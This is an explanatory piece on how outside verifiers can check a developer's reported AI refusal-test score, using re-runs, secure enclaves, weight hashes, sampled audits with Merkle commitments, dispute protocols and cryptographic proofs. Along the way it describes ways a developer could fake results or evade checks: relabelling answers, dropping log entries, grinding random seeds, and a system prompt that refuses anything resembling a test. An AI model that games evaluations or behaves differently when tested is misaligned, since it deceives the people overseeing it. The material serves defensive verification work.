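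Sometimes the developer publishes the 10,000 prompts and the refusal rate, 94.12%, but no seeds or individual responses. The verifier can re-run the prompts with fresh randomness and check whether the score is close. If each response is an independent draw, two honest runs should differ by more than about 65 refusals, or 0.65 percentage points, only about 5% of the time. Under that assumption, the margin is the same as for two random sets of prompts.

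This limit is usually too loose when both runs use the same prompts, because a model refuses some prompts every time and others never. Suppose it always refuses 9,000 of the prompts, never refuses 400, and refuses the other 600 about 69% of the time. The expected score is still 94.12%, but only the results for those 600 can vary. Two honestly conducted runs would differ by more than 32 refusals, or 0.32 percentage points, only about 5% of the time. As in Alimoğlu's experiment, the verifier can run the test several times and use the observed variation to set a tighter limit.

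A wider limit makes slight cheating harder to detect. Suppose the developer counted 50 harmful answers as refusals, so an honest count would have been 9,362. With the 65-refusal limit and independent draws, a single re-run would miss the cheating about two times in three. Averaging many re-runs would reduce the verifier's random error but not the developer's, since the developer reported only one run. Under the same assumptions, the limit therefore could not fall below about 46 refusals. In the example with 600 uncertain prompts, the 32-refusal limit would catch the cheating more than four times in five.

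Agreement on the score is weaker evidence than agreement on each prompt, because many different sets of responses give the same total. Two models could each refuse 9,412 of 10,000 prompts and still differ on 1,176, if each refused all 588 prompts that the other answered. In a milder case, *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that the same model won overall in all ten gradings, although the grader's verdict changed at least once on 20% of the prompts.

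Individual labels would show the 50 false refusals much more clearly. With the original seeds and closely matched hardware, those prompts would show up as mismatches. Without the seeds, two honestly reported runs in the example would disagree on about 258 of the 600 uncertain prompts, so a single disagreement would mean little. But the verifier could run every prompt ten times. If the 50 false refusals came from the 400 prompts that the model never refuses, none of those re-runs would produce a refusal. An uncertain prompt would produce no refusals in ten runs only about once in 100,000 sets of ten.

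Other summary statistics have similar weaknesses. One common check, which requires no seed, uses the average probability that the verifier's model gives to the recorded tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by compressing a model and then adjusting the temperature until the average matched the original model's. Detection fell almost to chance, but comparing tokens under a shared seed still worked.

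A mismatch can be hard to interpret, as a comparison of companies that serve Kimi K2 shows. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published this model's weights. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the test, which sends Moonshot's prompts to another company's service and compares the resulting tool calls with those from the official service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies' services were only 61% to 72% similar to the official one.

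A low figure could mean that a company secretly compressed the model to save money, but it could also have a more innocent cause. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of debugging K2's tool calls, recommends using copies of the model with updated chat templates. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported for a later model, K2 Thinking, to wrong settings for choosing tokens. Moonshot's newer test suite therefore checks that a service enforces the right temperature and top-p before running any benchmarks. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

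## How can an outsider test the same weights when they are secret?

Checks like the one on Kimi K2 depend on public weights, but the developers of most leading models keep theirs secret. An outsider who wants to check the 94.12% must find a way to run the weights without anyone leaking them, and find out whether customers get the same weights.

Outside evaluators often have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep test questions out of training data and prevent dangerous ones from leaking. Testing a model through the developer's ordinary online service protects the weights but reveals every question to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, and not the fully private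 one.

### Premises, secure rooms and escrow

The simplest arrangement is for the verifier to work on the developer's premises. The weights stay in place, and the right chips and software are already there, which makes it easier to match the original results exactly. But the verifier has to trust the developer's machines, which could load a different model or record the questions. A contract can forbid recording, but in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) doubt that contracts and promises not to keep logs can rule out questions accidentally leaking into training data.

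An outsider can test secret weights in a secure room, on computers that neither side controls alone. Both sides inspect the machines, disconnect them from outside networks, guard them during the test and wipe them afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small computing clusters of this kind for rival governments and lists building them as an open task. The outsider relies less on the developer's honesty, but the developer has to let a copy of the weights, its most valuable file, leave its data centre.

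With escrow, the developer deposits a copy of the weights with a custodian, who releases it later under conditions set in advance. Nobody outside can test the model before then, so escrow can't inform the decision to launch it. It could still deter lying, because the developer knows that outsiders will eventually re-run the test. How much it deters depends on whether exposing a false figure would still harm the developer by then.

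### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. It could let the two sides test the model now, without showing each other their secrets. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. Following Trask and colleagues' description, the refusal test could work like this:

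1. The two sides agree on the software, including the operating system, the serving program and the scoring code. Ideally, anyone who builds it from the published source gets the same files, bit for bit.
2. One side rents a server and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the server's owner can't read it.
3. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next before handing over control. This produces a chain of hashes that covers the whole set of programs.
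4. The enclave creates another pair of keys for receiving secrets. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the software hashes, the public half of this pair and a random number that the checking party has just supplied. The random number rules out an old statement.
5. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from its own build. If they match, the developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the verifier does the same with the 10,000 prompts.
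6. The enclave runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed to, such as the number of refusals. It signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the weights, prompts and code.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the key to its memory disappears.

The developer may also want to hide parts of the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose showing the verifier the code with the secret parts blacked out. Software then checks that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

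*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chip maker's enclaves, explains that an attestation identifies the code but does not show that it works properly. If the scoring code miscounts refusals, the enclave will sign the wrong number.

### Tests inside enclaves

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an early prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors without a GPU. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. They compared it with a 16-bit version on a GPU outside an enclave:

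| | Enclave, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its figures imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens. Using the enclave roughly doubled that, so doing without a GPU multiplied the cost far more than the enclave did. At these rates, the invented refusal test, with 1.4 million tokens of answers, would take almost nine days and cost about $81 in the enclave, compared with about two hours and less than $2 on the GPU.

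Enclaves can now include GPUs. In the pilot that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave with one H100 GPU. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. They came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, an independent auditing institute, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a second test with its own private prompts. An earlier trial, in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's institute, used the tiny GPT-2 model and a five-row sample of a benchmark.

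In the pilot, Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system bit for bit because the build needs private signing keys. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own service signed and checked the enclave's attestation. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run such a test and greatly reduce the risk of accidental leaks, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could catch a developer that deliberately loaded the wrong weights.

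Larger models need several GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown from confidential computing on a server with eight Nvidia B200s. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Keeping the losses this low required careful configuration and modified software. On one GPU, a smaller model lost 34% to 39% with the standard version of SGLang.

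The loss is also larger for short answers, because encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows the reading of the prompt most. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was about 14%. A refusal test has short answers, but a loss of 14% or somewhat more would hardly matter for 10,000 prompts.

Matching the original results exactly could be a bigger problem. The GPUs' protected mode blocks a feature that some kernels use to send data to several GPUs at once, so the software has to use an alternative. If the alternative adds numbers in a different order, the enclave's values could differ from those on the developer's normal servers. A developer that wants an exact match should therefore run the original test in protected mode too.

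Memory limits the size of the model. Each B200 in this test had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so all eight together had about 1.46 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight, which fits, but 2 terabytes at 16 bits, which doesn't. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on verifying AI, describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

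Spreading a model over several servers is difficult because the protected mode blocks direct transfers between GPU memory and the network. The data has to take a slower route through each server's main processor. A safety test can tolerate more delay than a commercial service, so this may be mainly an engineering problem. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters next but haven't shown that the method works on them.

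### Trusting the chip maker and the host

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's certification keys leak, or if it helps one side cheat, a false statement could carry a valid signature. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them.

It also matters who hosts the machine, because someone with physical access may be able to break the enclave. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from enclaves by attaching a device to the server's memory. SecurityWeek reports that one of these attacks worked on the latest Intel and AMD enclaves and also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist people with physical access. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, enclave designs have tended to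 sacrifice physical protection for speed.

*TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are safer because the attacker has to reach the hardware. This reassures a developer worried about thieves, but if the developer owns the data centre, it doesn't reassure a verifier who suspects the developer. If the verifier hosts the machine instead, the developer has to worry about the security of its weights. A neutral cloud company is a better host, and a jointly guarded room for the enclave would be safer still. Rival governments would probably need the room, since Baker and colleagues expect checks that rely on chips' built-in features to remain possible to circumvent until the technology improves substantially.

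Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on enclaves from different manufacturers. Someone faking the results would then have to defeat every enclave to make the false results match. But each extra enclave holds another copy of the weights and prompts, which increases the risk of theft because a thief needs to break into only one.

### Matching the tested weights to the deployed ones

A developer may be tempted to submit a cautious version of a model, which might do better in a safety audit, and sell a more permissive one, which might attract more customers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that conveys nothing about how it works. A hash of the weights reveals just as little, and the developer can't reuse it for different weights. The developer would publish the hash of each deployed version, and the enclave would sign a statement that includes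 the hash of the weights it tested.

The hash has to cover the files that the servers load, because a compressed version has a different hash and may behave differently. Suppose the 16-bit version refused 9,412 prompts, but customers get a 4-bit version that refuses 9,300. A hash of the 16-bit file would identify the model that was tested but not the one customers use.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer can have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. The researchers say the developer can then deploy the full model and present the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. Testing the deployed version directly is safer, because the two versions' exam scores differed by 7.5 percentage points in their own results, although part of that gap came from a difference in how much text each could process at once.

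A published hash doesn't show which weights are on the server, so Schnabl and colleagues would run the public service in enclaves too. Before sending a question, a user could check the hash of the model and its test result. Each answer would come with a signed statement linking it to the question, the weights and the test result. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version is running looks feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to specific weights.

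### A version hash, a recorded test and a delayed release

The forum post on public replay of AI tests combines several of these ideas. Its author compares AI models with operating systems, whose makers can publish a hash for every component. The proposal has three parts:

1. The developer includes a hash in the name of every deployed version and makes the model's outputs repeatable.
2. The developer runs its published safety tests inside an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and the attestation in a form that nobody can alter later.
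3. The developer places an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a release schedule. Outsiders can then check the hash and replay the transcripts.

Until the release, the developer could offer cryptographic proofs of particular outputs instead.

The release could happen on a fixed date or when some condition is met. The post's example of a condition is that public models surpass the escrowed one on every risk the developer tracks. A fixed date is easier to enforce, but the model might still be dangerous on that date. A condition based on risk avoids this but lets the developer argue that it hasn't been met, so somebody else should probably decide. The custodian should also keep the software and the record of run conditions, which an exact replay needs.

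A developer could run the test in ten enclaves and publish only the best result, so a complete transcript of one run doesn't rule out selective reporting. To prevent this, the rules could require the developer to announce each run in a public log before it starts and to publish every result.

### System prompts, filters and routing

Customers use more than the weights. The developer may add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation. It may also run filters that block some questions before they reach the model, or some answers before they reach the customer. Changing the system prompt or the filters can change the refusal rate without changing the hash of the weights.

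Suppose the model alone refuses 8,900 of the 10,000 prompts, and a filter blocks another 512. The developer reports 9,412 refusals, but a verifier who tests only the weights gets 8,900. Both numbers are correct. A business customer whose contract leaves out the filter would see the lower refusal rate, so the developer needs to say which set-up it tested.

The developer can also hash these other parts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes an enclave that attests to the prompt template and scoring rules along with the model. It also describes a Microsoft service whose published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt.

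A hash would show whether the system prompt had changed without disclosing its text, which matters because Bucknall and colleagues warn that details of a safeguard can help people get around it. But a verifier who sees only the hash can't tell whether the system prompt contains an instruction to refuse anything that looks like a test. The verifier needs to read the system prompt in confidence, or at least test the complete system with prompts the developer couldn't have anticipated.

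Some services also route questions to different models, such as sending easy ones to a cheaper model, so a single hash can't identify the service. The developer would have to publish a hash for every model and for the routing rules, and each answer would need a signed record of which model produced it. If customers encrypt their questions for an enclave, any router or filter that reads them must also run inside an enclave, where an attestation can cover it.

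### Legal powers to demand access

All these arrangements need the developer's cooperation unless the law can compel it, as it now can in the European Union. Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has gathered from the developer is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

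The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may request, including the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This would be enough for a re-run on the developer's premises. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the Commission's access, which helps keep the test questions private. Any request must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the appointed experts must keep what they see confidential.

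It isn't yet clear how often the Commission will use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes them as requests for information, which is a milder step than demanding the model.

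American law addresses outside testing less directly. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Senator Cantwell's federal plan includes a role for government testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that would let the government stop a release. Neither federal proposal is law, so American verifiers will usually need the developer's permission to test secret weights.

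## How does a selective audit work, and how many re-runs does it need?

In a selective audit, the verifier re-runs only a random sample of the recorded entries. A verifier with access to the weights could repeat all 10,000 prompts of the refusal test, which might be practical if the answers are short. But an exact re-run also requires recreating every batch, and a public service answers far more than 10,000 prompts.

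### Commit, draw, open, re-run

For the refusal test, the audit could work like this:

1. The developer finishes the test and puts the 10,000 entries in a fixed order. Each entry holds the prompt, settings, output tokens, label and run conditions.
2. The developer adds a long random number, called a salt, to each entry and hashes the two together. Without the salt, anyone could guess a short entry and confirm the guess by hashing it.
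3. The developer hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash, its root, commits the developer to every entry. The developer sends the root to the verifier.
4. The verifier acknowledges the root and only then draws a random sample of entry numbers.
5. The developer opens the chosen entries by handing over their contents, their salts and the 14 or so hashes that connect each one to the root. The verifier recomputes the root to confirm that nothing has changed.
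6. The verifier re-runs the chosen entries and compares the results with the record.

*ReplayAudit* follows the same order for fine-tuning, with one entry per training step. It treats a missing entry as a failed audit, and the refusal test would need that rule too. If 412 of the 10,000 entries were false, a sample of 72 would contain about three of them on average. A developer that could blame a disk failure for up to three missing entries could withhold the false ones and would pass the audit about two times in three.

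### Why the sample has to come last

A developer that knew the sample in advance could run those 72 prompts honestly and invent the other 9,928 answers. The commitment has to come first so that the developer can't rewrite entries after learning which ones the verifier will check.

A developer can manipulate the sample if a fixed formula calculates it from the root. Changing one salt produces a new root and a new sample, so the developer can keep changing the salt until the sample misses every false entry. With 412 false entries and a sample of 72, this would take about 21 attempts on average. *Seal, Then Sample* tested a similar attack on GPT-2. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the attacker only had to redo part of the commitment, not re-run the model.

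The randomness therefore has to come from an outside source, after the commitment. The verifier can supply it, or both sides can use a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. The *ReplayAudit* design combines the record's final hash with the first beacon number published after the verifier's acknowledgement, so a third party can check the draw later. The working prototype used locally generated random numbers instead.

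The audit must also limit the developer to one record per test. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a developer could otherwise register many records, wait for the beacon and submit one whose problems fall outside the sample. Letting the developer pick the beacon round, or start again after claiming a technical problem, creates the same loophole.

### How many re-runs are enough?

Let p be the share of entries that are false and k the number of entries in the sample. One randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − p. All k are true with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is

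P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the model's true refusal rate were 90%, or 9,000 refusals in 10,000 entries. The developer reported 9,412, so at least 412 labels would be false, and p, the share of false labels, would be at least 0.0412. If the verifier re-ran k = 72 entries, the chance of missing every false one, (1 − p)^k, would be at most about 0.048, so the verifier would have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

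The formula assumes that the verifier might draw the same entry twice. Drawing without repeats works slightly better, because each true entry the verifier removes leaves a higher share of false ones behind. *TensorCommitments* (2026) includes a short proof that it never does worse. If f of N entries are false, the exact chance of missing them all is (N − f)/N × (N − f − 1)/(N − 1) and so on, for k factors. The table uses this exact version for N = 10,000:

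| False entries | Chance that 72 re-runs find one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | 95% | 71 |
| 100 | 52% | 294 |
| 50 | 30% | 581 |
| 10 | 7% | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.72% | 9,500 |

A small sample is therefore good at exposing a badly inflated refusal rate and nearly useless for finding one false entry.

If all 72 re-runs match, the verifier can be fairly confident that no more than about 4% of the entries are false. As a rule of thumb, if all k re-runs match, the 95% upper limit on the share of false entries is about 3/k. With 300 matches the limit is 1%, or 100 entries, so the refusal rate in this test was probably at least 93.12%.

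A mismatch shows that something is wrong but gives little information about how much. If three of the 72 sampled entries were false, the share of false entries in the whole record could plausibly be from about 1% to 12%. The verifier would need a larger sample to estimate the true refusal rate.

These numbers also assume that a re-run always exposes a false entry, which is reasonable when the verifier can demand an exact match. If the comparison allows tolerance and catches only a share q of false entries, p becomes p × q in the formula. With q at two thirds, the verifier needs 108 re-runs instead of 72. *IMMACULATE* gives a more extreme example. If a company cheats on 10% of requests, and checking one of those requests has only a 1% chance of exposing the cheating, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

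### Auditing a large service

The formula doesn't include the total number of records. If the same share of records is false and the sample is a small part of the whole, 72 re-runs work about as well on ten billion records as on 10,000.

Cankaya uses this to estimate how much computing an audit of a large service would take. The verifier re-runs 3,200 sequences, each a prompt and its answer. If 0.1% of the service's records are false, the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one. At an average of 6,000 tokens per sequence, the sample contains about 19 million tokens. OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to many models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, so the audit would repeat roughly a hundred-thousandth of one day's computing. Ten times as many re-runs would give the same 96% chance if only 0.01% of records were false.

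The verifier might not need GPUs. Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could do the raw arithmetic in a day, though imitating a GPU's rounding would multiply the work by at least ten. The same reasoning gives at least 2,750 processors for the most demanding case considered, which has 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens.

The 96% chance of detection depends on how the verifier draws the sample. Cankaya's 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64, but the formula treats them as independent draws. That works if false records are scattered across batches. If the developer instead falsified every record in 0.1% of batches, 50 randomly chosen batches would include a false one only about 5% of the time. *Seal, Then Sample* gives a similar warning about checking several requests together, because they share a single draw. The verifier could take one sequence from each of 3,200 batches,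 but on a GPU this might mean recreating all 3,200 batches, which would take up to 64 times as much computation.

Even a well-drawn sample can miss a lot of cheating in absolute terms. At OpenRouter's scale, 0.1% of a day's traffic is more than 300,000 sequences.

### Entries that never reach the record

The verifier can sample only what the developer logged. Suppose the developer ran 10,458 prompts and the model refused 9,412 of them, a rate of 90%. The developer then deletes 458 of the harmful answers and commits to the remaining 10,000 entries, which raises the recorded refusal rate to 94.12%. Every remaining entry is genuine, so the verifier could re-run all 10,000 without finding a mismatch.

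For a test, the best remedy is for the developer to commit to the prompts, the seeds and the number of attempts per prompt before the run. The verifier later checks that the record has exactly one entry for each planned attempt. Someone else should supply the seeds, after the developer has committed to the weights, so that the developer can't run the test several times and submit the best result.

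A public service has no such list, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. The verifier therefore needs other evidence that the log is complete. One source is the rounding in the reported results, which an unreported request in the same batch can change. Another is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic going in and out of a server. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a scheme for treaties between states that would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. A separate data centre, inspected by both sides, would run the checks without exposing secrets. They think such a system could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but it would be far too elaborate for checking one company's refusal rate.

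### Rare entries that matter most

A uniform sample gives every entry the same chance of selection, no matter how dangerous it is. If the developer had relabelled a single nerve-agent recipe as a refusal, 72 re-runs would almost certainly miss it.

When the verifier knows where the serious entries are, it can re-run all of them and a sample of the rest. If 200 of the prompts concern nerve agents, for example, it can re-run all 200 and draw 72 from the others. These 272 re-runs are certain to include any false entry in the dangerous category.

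*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into a model's training data. The tampering affects only a small part of the full training record, all of it in the inputs. Checking 10% of the relevant input blocks detected the attack 90% of the time, much better than spreading the checks over the whole record.

It is harder to target a sample when the verifier has to guess where the problems are. *ReplayAudit* ranks training steps by how unusual their reported statistics look. It draws about 80% of the sample from the top 15% of steps, or takes all of those steps if they are too few, and draws the rest at random from the steps not yet chosen. The researchers planted faults in 100-step training runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights. They then calculated how many steps an auditor would have to sample for a 90%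 chance of selecting a faulty one, and timed audits of those sizes on an honest run:

| Planted fault | Uniform sample | Targeted sample | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high, 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high, 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped, 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The learning rate controls how far each step changes the weights, so raising it left visible traces. The skipped updates didn't look unusual, and the auditor wasted most of the sample on steps without faults. In the first case, audit time fell by less than the sample size did, because the auditor has to replay every step from the last saved checkpoint to reach the chosen one. The savings are also somewhat overstated, since the researchers used their knowledge of the planted faults to set the sample sizes.

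A dishonest developer can also report statistics that make false entries look ordinary, so part of the sample should always be random. In the refusal test, the verifier could choose entries better without the developer's statistics. It could run all 10,000 prompts once on whatever chips it has, without trying to match the batches, and then exactly re-run the entries where its label differs from the developer's.

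If the weights are public, many people can share the work and check everything. Donaghy and colleagues plan this for Open-1B, where each volunteer would certify individual training steps. Assigning the steps helps, because volunteers who choose at random will duplicate each other's work. If 10,000 people each re-ran one randomly chosen entry of the refusal test, they would cover only about 63% of the record.

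### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

When a re-run doesn't match, the developer may claim that the verifier made the mistake. A third party could repeat the whole computation, but this takes a lot of computing power, which the third party may not have.

A referee can save computation by re-running only the first step where the two sides' hashes differ. Both sides began that step in the same state, so at least one of them got it wrong. Arun and colleagues, who use this method for AI models, trace it to a 2013 paper by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on ordinary computer programs.

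*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) applies this method to training AI models. A client who suspects the company that trained a model asks an auditor to repeat the training. The company and the auditor each save hashes of the weights at the same checkpoints and build a Merkle tree from them. If the roots match, there is nothing to dispute. If they differ, the two sides work down the tree and, at each level, follow the earliest branch where their hashes differ. With 1,024 checkpoints, they find the first disagreement in ten rounds. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, and can penalise either the company or an auditor who raised a false alarm.

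The method fails if honest parties get different results, which can happen on different types of GPU. To prevent this, Srivastava and colleagues have the company compute in 64 bits, round the results to 32 bits and record which way it rounded when a value fell close to a rounding boundary. The auditor copies those choices. On three types of GPU, this gave identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. The company could influence the result slightly by choosing how to round, though the auditor needed to correct only a few dozen values per training step at most.

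Arun and colleagues find the disputed training step first and then the disputed operator within it, which reduces the referee's work by a factor of about 100. In each round, the two sides send a list of checkpoint hashes and then re-run the disputed stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints, instead of halving the range each time. With 20 checkpoints per round, each side repeats less than 6% of the training.

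In the refusal test, the two sides might disagree about token 57 of the answer to prompt 3,107. A neutral referee would need the inputs to one operator, and Arun and colleagues say an operator can be split until it takes only tens of megabytes of memory. The referee could therefore settle the dispute without receiving the whole secret model.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to chips that don't produce identical bits. Each operator has its own tolerance, and each round of the search continues into the first part of the model where the difference exceeds that tolerance. Reaching a single operator took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. If a worst-case limit on rounding error can't settle the dispute, a committee re-runs the operator and votes.

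### Accepting results unless someone objects

A dispute procedure lets people accept every result by default and investigate only when someone objects. Computer scientists call this optimistic verification. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes its use by Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process blockchain transactions.

*EigenAI* applies selective auditing to language models. The company running the model publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer, and anyone can object during a fixed period. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen verifiers re-run the request, but they can't impose a penalty. In a full challenge, a larger committee re-runs it inside secure enclaves, compares the answers byte by byte and votes. A company that loses the vote forfeits money it deposited in advance. EigenCloud, the company behind the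 service, announces in its post *Deterministic Inference Is Here* that the service is already in live use.

This adds almost no work while nobody objects, but a false result becomes final if nobody checks it in time. One honest verifier is enough to notice a false answer in EigenAI's system, but the verdict is reliable only if honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the deposits. Arun and colleagues' method needs at least one honest party among those who ran the computation. If they are all dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong answer.

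Objectors also need the weights. *TAO* is designed for public models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, whereas the developer of a secret model decides who can challenge its results. Yao and colleagues combine voluntary challenges with random audits, so some results are checked even when nobody volunteers. If audits and challenges together cover 5% of results, a false result has about a 5% chance of exposure, and whether that deters cheating depends on the penalty. With secret weights there may be few or no volunteers, so random audits would have to provide nearly all of that 5%.

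## How does a live cryptographic check work, and how does it differ from a selective audit?

In a live cryptographic check, the developer makes a proof for every output when the model produces it or soon after. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without having the weights, whereas few outsiders can take part in a selective audit if the developer keeps its weights secret. Unlike an enclave's signature, the proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker.

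The process has four steps:

1. The developer converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, with an exact rule for every rounding.
2. The developer commits to the converted weights.
3. After running the model on a prompt, the developer produces a proof that every step from the prompt to the answer followed the rules.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

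With random challenges, checking every step of a large model's run is much faster than repeating the run, which takes trillions of multiplications.

### How a random number replaces a recomputation

Suppose the model multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The developer reports the product C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check C without multiplying the matrices again, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10, and treats them as a column r. B times r is (75, 101), and A times that result is (277, 629). C times r is also (277, 629), so C passes. If the developer had reported 51 instead of 50, C times r would have been (277, 639), and the check would have failed.

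The check saves nothing with matrices this small. But with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million. A wrong product can still pass if the errors cancel out. If the verifier picks each random number from two billion possibilities, the chance that a wrong product passes is at most one in two billion.

The developer has to commit to C before learning r. If it knew that r would be (3, 10), it could report (33, 53) as the second row, because 33 × 3 + 53 × 10 is also 629. For the same reason, the verifier in a selective audit draws the sample after the developer has committed.

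This check requires the verifier to know both matrices, and one of them usually holds the weights. Many proof systems for large models solve this with the sumcheck protocol, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe in a survey of what makes these proofs expensive. Take the top-right entry of C, which is 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. Write the pair (1, 2) as the line a(x) = 1 + x, which equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. In the same way, write the weights (6, 8) as b(x) = 6 + 2x. Multiplying the two lines gives g(x) = 6 + 8x + 2x². The check then works like this:

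1. The developer sends the claimed sum, 22, and the polynomial g.
2. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 16 = 22.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 96.
4. The developer reports that a(5) = 6 and b(5) = 16, and proves that these values agree with its commitments. The verifier confirms that 6 × 16 = 96.

A developer that claimed a sum of 23 would need a different polynomial to pass the second step, such as 6 + 9x + 2x². At x = 5 this equals 101, which doesn't match 96. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a random x will almost never be one of them.

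Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The verifier does only a few operations in each round. At the end, the verifier needs the value of the weights' polynomial at a single random point.

The developer must also prove that this value comes from the committed weights. Opening a few randomly chosen weights would almost certainly miss one altered weight among billions, so *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, applies a Reed–Solomon code before hashing. This code turns a list of numbers into one twice as long, and changing a single number in the original changes more than half of the longer list. A modest random sample of positions in the longer list is then very likely to expose the change.

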